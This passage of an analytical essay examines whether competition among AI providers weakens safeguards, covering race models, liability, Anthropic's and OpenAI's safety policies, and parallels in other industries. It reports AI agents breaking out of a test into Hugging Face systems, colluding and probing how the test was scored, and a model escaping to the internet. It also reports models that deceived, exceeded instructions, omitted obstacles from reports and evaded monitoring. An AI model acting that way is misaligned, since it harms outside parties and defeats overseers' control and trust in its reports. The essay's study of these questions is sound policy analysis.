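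The theorem for personalised models requires each provider's payoff to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's own payoff to be close to a non-negative mix of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider that knew only what every provider knows. This result still holds when users with unusual wishes join, whereas in a market of identical models a single newcomer can make things worse for everyone else. Identical models give a similar guarantee only under stricter conditions, for instance when each provider's payoff is itself a mix of the users' payoffs and it can reveal everything it knows. In survey data, with demographic groups as the users, the approximation errors were roughly 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition.

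Personalisation helps only where users have a real choice. The paper cites earlier work showing that a sole provider can use private messages to exploit each person separately. The teacher whose school has tied her to one company's office software is closer to that situation. Even when a user is free to leave, her current assistant may have years of her conversations while its rivals have none, but the theorem assumes that each rival can offer her a tailored model from the start.

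### Who judges, and who else is affected

Both papers assume the user knows how useful each model is to her. Collina and colleagues admit that this is demanding, since she has to draw the right conclusions from everything the models tell her and act on them optimally. The doctor in the example would need to discover that one model's recommendations lead to better outcomes than the other's. She might be able to do so with ten thousand patients and good records, but a patient asking about his own illness sees one outcome and never learns how the other drug would have worked.

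Even a user with perfect judgement uses it to serve her own interests. Suppose a landlord wants a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving without quite breaking the law. The theorem predicts that competing providers will serve him as well as one that fully shared his aims, and it does not account for the tenant's interests. The paper on personalised models excludes harm to others by assumption, because each user's payoff depends only on her own action. So neither theorem gives a reason to expect that competition will make providers pay for safeguards that protect other people.

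### What users reward

Whether honesty wins customers depends on what customers like. The best evidence on that is *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four researchers, including Mrinank Sharma, who led it, worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were at the University of Toronto and had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

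The team used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read people's private chats. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe on three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for her, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

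Milder cases were more common in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or had a divine mission. In others, it wrote every message someone sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users regretted such messages as soon as they sent them.

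These rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate moderate from severe. The grading model was also Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. The team did publish its grading instructions so that other providers could repeat the work.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs, partly because those signs often included regret. It was still above average when users had come to believe something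 false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it could reflect something else the user liked. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more frank answer. Still, the result is awkward for Anthropic, so the company's interests probably didn't produce it.

Providers often train their models partly on what people prefer, using a preference model that scores possible answers by how good people would find them. The team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to draw the AI into taking over from the user. Picking the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Its scoring was therefore less skewed than raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

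If users choose by how an answer feels at the time, the theorem still applies, but competition brings providers close to what pleases users in the moment rather than what is good for them in the longer term. The gap between the two becomes a bias that all providers share, because they are all trying to please the same people. In the ten-task example, the honest provider collected 34 points only because the user recognised good advice and switched providers. If she instead prefers the model that offers to do everything, the honest provider loses her.

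The size of the gap probably depends on how soon users find out that an answer was bad. A programmer who runs code often knows within minutes whether it works, and can try another provider the same day. Someone who ends a relationship because an assistant called her partner a narcissist may never find out whether the assistant was right.

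## Why might more rivals mean weaker safeguards?

Collina and colleagues' theorems give no reason to expect that competing providers will pay for safeguards that protect people other than their customers. Some economists and AI researchers model AI development as a race, and in most of their models additional rivals push providers to drop safeguards that a provider without rivals would keep out of self-interest.

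### A contest in cutting corners

An invented contest, which comes from no published paper, shows how this can happen. Several firms compete for one prize, such as the lead in a new market. Each firm *i* chooses a level of corner-cutting, *r*ᵢ, between 0 and 1. Cutting corners saves time, so the firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the corner-cutting. It also causes accidents, and the winner keeps the prize only if no accident happens, which has probability 1 − *r*ᵢ. If the prize is worth 1, the firm can expect to gain

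(*r*ᵢ / Σ*r*ⱼ) × (1 − *r*ᵢ).

Suppose all *n* firms have chosen the same level *r*, and one of them considers raising its own level slightly. Its chance of winning grows at the proportional rate (*n* − 1)/(*nr*), while its chance of keeping the prize shrinks at the proportional rate 1/(1 − *r*). No firm wants to change its level when these rates are equal:

(*n* − 1)/(*nr*) = 1/(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

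A sole firm therefore cuts no corners. Two firms each choose *r* = 0.33, three choose 0.40 and five choose 0.44, and *r* stays below 0.5 however many firms join. Since *r* is also the winner's chance of an accident, adding one rival raises that chance from zero to one in three, and adding three more raises it by only another 11 percentage points.

The first rival matters most in this contest because a sole firm wins the prize however slowly it works, so it gains nothing by hurrying. Real monopolists do have reasons to hurry, since they want their revenue sooner and customers may decide to do without the product. If doing without counts as an extra competitor whose level is fixed at 0.1, a sole firm chooses a level of 0.23, two firms choose 0.36 and three choose 0.41. The first rival still matters most, but it adds 0.13 instead of 0.33.

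### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

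A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding the race. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the winner and a team gains little by skimping, but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

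Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. Lowering safety also raises the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster by *x*/*n*, because each of the *n* teams wins equally often. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. As teams are added, each is less likely to be the winner whose AI fails, so each has less reason to be careful.

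Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which they know everybody's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster, in per cent:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 56 | 72 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
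| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 | 12 | 27 |

More teams always raise the danger when everyone's capability is public. The most capable team wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer.

When teams know nothing, adding teams raises the danger only once enmity multiplied by the number of teams exceeds µ. With µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, up to four teams take full precautions, and a fifth brings the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Unlike in the corner-cutting contest, the first rival does no harm here, because the small advantage from skimping on precautions is not worth the risk until there are more teams.

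More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. But at enmity 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is already about 5 per cent or less.

Information about capability also raises the danger. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. At maximum enmity, they are safer knowing only their own capability than knowing everyone's, but the reverse can be true when enmity and µ are both low, as the table shows for µ = 1.

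AI providers can test each other's models on release, so they are probably closest today to the public-information case, in which every extra rival adds danger. They know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the result about information by adding luck. In its model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the state with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. Learning about a rival can make a state cut safety sharply if the two are close, but if they turn out to be far apart, both compete less hard. Unless small leads decide the race, the second effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information.

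### When a catastrophe would hit every firm

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whichever team caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not make everyone cautious.

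Suppose a firm believes that its rival is about to launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each firm £1 trillion. If the firm doesn't launch, it expects to lose £100 billion. If it launches a similar system first and the rival gives up, it still expects to lose £100 billion, but it may win the market. The expected loss is the same either way, so it gives the firm no reason to hold back, and this would be true even if the catastrophe would cost each firm £100 trillion. The argument fails if the firm's restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, for example because the rival would also slow down.

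Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for large numbers of firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has become a bad bet for each of them. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

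The critical number of firms also matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but with few firms it can make the outcome safer, because they put enough of the extra into safety. Above the critical number, it makes the outcome more dangerous.

In some models, danger can deter firms from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a rising safety threshold and share the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide their progress. Results probably differ between models because of different assumptions about whether a firm's restraint reduces the danger it faces.

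Gan's own model shows how the number of providers might change the risk. Each provider divides its computing between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Going slower on capability gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk in Gan's main scenario. A provider keeps slowing down until one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by less than a certain amount, its hurdle. With *N* providers, the hurdle is

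*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly cost of getting paid later, κ is how much a month's lead improves a provider's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the providers stand to earn. The cost *r* is multiplied by *N* because each provider counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. The other term is what a provider gains by taking the prize from its rivals.

The hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month for a sole provider, 5.0 per cent for two providers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent if a common rule sets every provider's pace to maximise their joint earnings, which is the same calculation a sole provider would make. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing providers, 75 with three and 81 with four or five. As in the corner-cutting contest, the first rival makes the largest difference.

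These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three providers would race at the speed that produces it. If the contest is half as decisive, the risk with three providers falls to 49 per cent. The model also assumes that, at any given pace, the number of providers does not affect the industry's total hazard. If each provider instead adds a fixed hazard, individual providers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five providers.

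Providers can offset part of the benefit of required safety work by doing more capability research. When every provider in Gan's model must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5, the risk with three providers falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if they didn't respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing, the most the rule allows.

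The customer evidence from Ramp and Vercel is mixed on how decisive the contest is. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers within months, so a lead does not settle who wins. But some developers move to a new model within weeks, so a provider that delays a release can lose work quickly.

### Everyday errors

Safety work sets a firm back in a race, but it can also save a firm money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where it does. One provider sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. The model covers everyday errors, such as abusive replies or bad advice, but not catastrophes. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use chatbots that cut their costs but might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each error damages an agency's reputation or brings a penalty.

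The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training that benefits every agency, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can pay for further training that benefits only itself, and the agencies then compete for customers. More training data makes errors rarer, with diminishing returns.

The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. If the agencies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), then by Tsoy's formulas a pound saved on errors is worth 1.3 times as much to an agency as to the industry when there are two agencies, and 2.3 times as much when there are five.

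Adding agencies does not necessarily make each one safer, though. With more rivals, each agency sells less, so it gains less from preventing errors. In the same example, if errors fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, an agency with four rivals aims for about 17 per cent less data than an agency with one. The provider has more reason to invest as agencies are added, because its training improves the service it sells to all of them. If there are enough agencies, the provider may do all the safety training.

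Even so, the provider may spend too little on training. Suppose extra training would cost it £6 million and save each of ten agencies £1 million. The provider and agencies together would gain £4 million, but if the provider can capture only half of each agency's saving through its fees, it collects £5 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

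Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. Rivals give each agency a better alternative, which lowers the provider's fee but leaves safety spending unchanged. So for everyday errors, this model gives no reason to think that more providers mean weaker safeguards. The sketch has to assume some cost of switching providers, because price competition would otherwise eliminate their profits and drive them out of the market.

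### Who pays for an accident

The travel agencies care about errors because errors cost them money. Many harms from AI fall on people who are neither customers nor owners of the AI company, such as someone whose savings a criminal steals with a chatbot's help. Economists call such a cost an externality. It causes a market failure when firms skip safeguards that would be worth their cost if everyone's losses counted.

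Suppose a provider could run a safety test that costs £50 million and makes a serious accident 1 percentage point less likely. An accident would cost the provider £2 billion in lost business and cost outsiders £20 billion. On average, the test would save the provider only £20 million, so the provider skips it, even though it would save the provider and outsiders £220 million between them.

Neither a monopoly nor an agreement among providers to slow down for their own benefit would remove this problem. Gan's common rule maximises the providers' joint earnings and leaves out losses to anybody else, so even the 6 per cent risk it produces may be far more than the public would accept. Competition can still make the problem worse, because waiting for the test costs more if customers can leave in the meantime, and price competition may reduce the profits that an accident would destroy. A sole provider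 with £6 billion at stake would save £60 million on average by running the test, so it would run it.

Competition can also strengthen safeguards, because customers can move to a rival after an accident. But they first have to learn of the accident, know which provider was responsible and care enough to leave. A traveller who gets bad advice from a chatbot can name the chatbot in a complaint. A fraud victim may not know that the criminal used AI, and the provider's other customers lost nothing, so they may have little reason to leave. If people blame AI in general, rivals share the damage to the responsible provider's reputation, and each provider again takes into account only part of the harm it causes.

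Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. If courts made the provider in the example pay a quarter of the outsiders' losses, the test would save it £70 million on average, and it would run the test. In the corner-cutting contest, suppose the winner loses the prize after an accident and also pays damages worth *L* times the prize. Each firm then chooses

*r* = (*n* − 1) / ((2*n* − 1)(1 + *L*)).

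If damages equal the prize, corner-cutting falls by half for any number of firms. With five firms, it falls from 0.44 to 0.22, and reducing it to 0.01 would take damages of about 43 times the prize.

The effect of liability also depends on whether it is new or only moved from one company to another. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider only raises the fee the provider charges them. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the errors. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall. Strong competition can push the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry and its customers together. With moderately close substitutes, as in the earlier example, this happens once there are eight or more agencies. But that comparison leaves out harm to consumers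 that companies don't compensate. When Tsoy includes it, the best level of spending usually rises, unless many errors would remain however much anyone spent on training. In that case, safer AI would lower costs and increase sales, and the additional sales would bring more of the unpreventable errors.

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A provider with £10 billion in assets would lose the same amount whether an accident cost £10 billion or £10 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. Liability can therefore give providers a strong reason to prevent errors like the travel agencies', but it adds much less to their reasons for preventing the catastrophes in the race models.

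## Have AI companies weakened safeguards because of their rivals?

The race models predict that a provider with close rivals will take fewer precautions than it would alone. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for when they will hold back a dangerous model, and readers can compare versions to see what each company has added or dropped. Both companies have rewritten their rules to take rivals' actions into account. In the second half of 2026, both also stopped some of their work for safety reasons while competing hard for customers.

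### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Its central promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Neither promise depended on what rivals did.

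Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Its appendix on competitors describes three situations and what the company will do in each.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
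| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the pace of 2018–2024 into one.

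None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and cannot yet show that it is safe. The policy requires Anthropic to wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but not if a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind. Anthropic does promise to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever rivals do. Version 3.1 also makes clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, though a company can do that without a policy.

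Anthropic presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all companies took care but no company wants to do so alone. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that it has not yet faced this choice, so it loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

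Anthropic also had a reason besides competition to change its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company without rivals would have had some of the same temptation, since a pause would delay its income too.

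People also disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had pushed for the new version wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the same post on LessWrong, a discussion site, replied that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, so the change to a conditional one was "massive". Both can be right, because the old promise was weaker than it looked, but breaking it would have embarrassed the company, which can now carry on in the same circumstances without breaking a promise.

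The new version is stricter in other respects. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has blacked out important parts. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) online list of changes. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, still has the appendix containing the promises about competitors.

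That list also shows safeguards that Anthropic loosened without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of safety tests from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing left too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025 it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its more dangerous models. Competition may have influenced these decisions, but the published reasons don't show that it did.

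### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. OpenAI rates its models High or Critical for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in a field if another company releases a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

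The conditions limit how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50, OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since attackers would use the rival's model instead. The clause requires OpenAI to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know about it.

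Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions without that clause. The framework tells the internal committee that decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions don't apply to this step. The committee may therefore accept a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous because several similar ones are already on sale.

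There is less public evidence on how much testing OpenAI does. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. Competition is an obvious explanation, but automation could account for part of the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests for every important model and uses slower expert studies when the automated results leave doubt.

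Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had also accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. OpenAI's framework is ambiguous, because it lists the requirement under long-range autonomy but words it to apply to any model with a High rating. Since OpenAI both writes and interprets the rule, it can easily choose the more lenient reading when it wants to launch a model.

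The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the safety team responsible for the framework in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated. It reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find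 out how the test was scored.

OpenAI then slowed some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training prepares a model for release by rewarding good behaviour. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run. It described the measures as part of a wider tightening and only partly a reaction to the attack.

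According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It now requires close monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more computing. On the same chips, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 120.

Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The company said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

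On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). A week later OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

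By December 2026 most of these restraints had ended.

| Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in deployment-focused training | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | OpenAI started the run on 28 August |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's stop on training its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
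| OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which also announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

The pauses were short, but some changes outlasted them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors most of their internal use. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

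Outsiders have checked only some of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

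GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the scrapped GPT-6.1, is the best test of whether OpenAI's standards held. OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 fell short in staying within its authority and in reporting its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra in most respects but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The new model was also better at evading one form of monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for publishing these results but thinks it is losing ground because the scores are similar while the models are becoming more capable.

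OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so the new model may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But one of its reported weaknesses is close to the fault OpenAI had given as a reason for holding GPT-6.1 back. OpenAI accepted a delay of about six weeks, then released a model that was worse in one relevant respect than GPT-6, which was already on sale.

### Do rivals explain these decisions?

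Anthropic and OpenAI both cite rivals in their rules, but a company has reason to do so even if rivals were not decisive, because "our competitors would overtake us" sounds better than "the safeguards cost too much". The rules also became harder to follow as models improved. Anthropic's promise to pause required little of it in 2023, when no model was close to the danger levels. The company might have rewritten that promise in 2026 even if it had no rivals, but nobody can test this.

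The pauses are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped work despite its rivals, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But it did so after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, regulation or another attack. Anthropic was slowing some of its training in the same weeks, so each company probably lost less ground than it would have at another time. Neither company has shown what it would do if it found a serious danger that no one else knew about while a rival was about to release a better model.

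Customers may also have rewarded some of this caution. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions and conceals what it did. GPT-6.1 was faulty as well as dangerous, so OpenAI's decision to scrap it fits Tsoy's model, in which everyday errors cost companies money. Customers seem to care less about promises about catastrophes. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April 2026, two months after it made its pause conditional. The change may have cost it some sales, but evidently not enough to stop its growth.

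### Industries where researchers measured the effect

Researchers have only a few AI companies to compare, but in other industries they can draw on thousands of garages and bond issuers and decades of flight records. Studies of these industries have found that competition weakens safeguards in some cases but not others.

#### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State requires motorists to have their vehicles' emissions tested at private garages. Motorists want their vehicles to pass, while the pollution harms everyone nearby. Because the state limits what garages can charge, they may compete for customers by illegally passing vehicles that should fail.

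*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed, and new garages appeared to use leniency to win their first customers. The study inferred cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly, so it had to allow for differences between the vehicles each garage tested. But the loss of customers points to a clear motive for cheating.

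An earlier study of Californian garages, Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), found the same motive. Motorists were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car in an emissions test than to one that had failed it. They could influence garages by taking their business elsewhere, an option not open to other people who breathed the exhaust.

#### Credit ratings

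A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower chooses the agency and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from roughly a tenth of the market in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch gained more of the market with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely tied to the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The last two results matter because higher ratings alone could mean that borrowers had become safer.

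Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed the main finding, arguing that Fitch may have grown most in industries that would have had higher ratings anyway. After allowing for lasting differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on who pays the new competitor. Xia (2014) studied the arrival of Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay. After Egan-Jones began to rate a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company became more accurate and responded faster to bad news. Competition for borrowers' money may have made ratings worse, while a rival paid by investors made overly generous ratings easier to spot.

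#### Airlines

The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, and many new airlines entered the market. Accident rates kept falling over the following decade, although critics had expected airlines to cut spending on maintenance and training. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992) found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

This does not prove that competition was harmless, because accident rates had been falling before 1978 as aircraft and navigation improved, and they might have fallen faster without deregulation. In an earlier study of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, especially at the smaller airlines. Competition that lowers profits could therefore make individual airlines less safe.

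Two things probably protected passengers. First, people hear about a crash and know which airline it was, so passengers can avoid that airline and insurers can charge it more. Second, the government deregulated only prices and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to set safety standards for every airline, so a new competitor could charge lower fares but could not legally save money by skipping required maintenance.

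#### Which industry does AI resemble?

AI resembles airlines when the customer suffers the harm and can tell who caused it. Examples are an agent that deletes a firm's files and the faults in GPT-6.1. AI is closer to emissions testing when the harm falls on others, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud someone. A provider that refuses too many requests may then lose legitimate customers along with the criminal, as a strict garage loses motorists. The comparison is not exact, because most motorists who fail want a lax test, whereas few AI customers want a dangerous product. They mostly want a capable one that refuses little and arrives soon.

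The Hugging Face attack falls between the two. The victim was not OpenAI's customer for the test, but the attack became public and people knew whose agents were responsible. If a model made it slightly easier to build a biological weapon, the public might never learn of its role, and a catastrophe could come too late for customers to punish anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, although deciding that it has can delay their own product. The nearest parallel is credit ratings, but ratings agencies at least judge other companies. Legal standards alone would not remove this conflict of interest if providers still did the checking themselves, as New York's garages did when they all had to apply the same standard.

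## Does price competition among providers speed the replacement of workers?

Competition among providers lowers prices, which could speed up the replacement of workers. An employer who finds AI slightly too expensive this year may find it cheap enough after the next price cut. How often that happens depends on how large the provider's fee is compared with the other costs of automating a job, such as checking the results.

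### The price cuts of 2026

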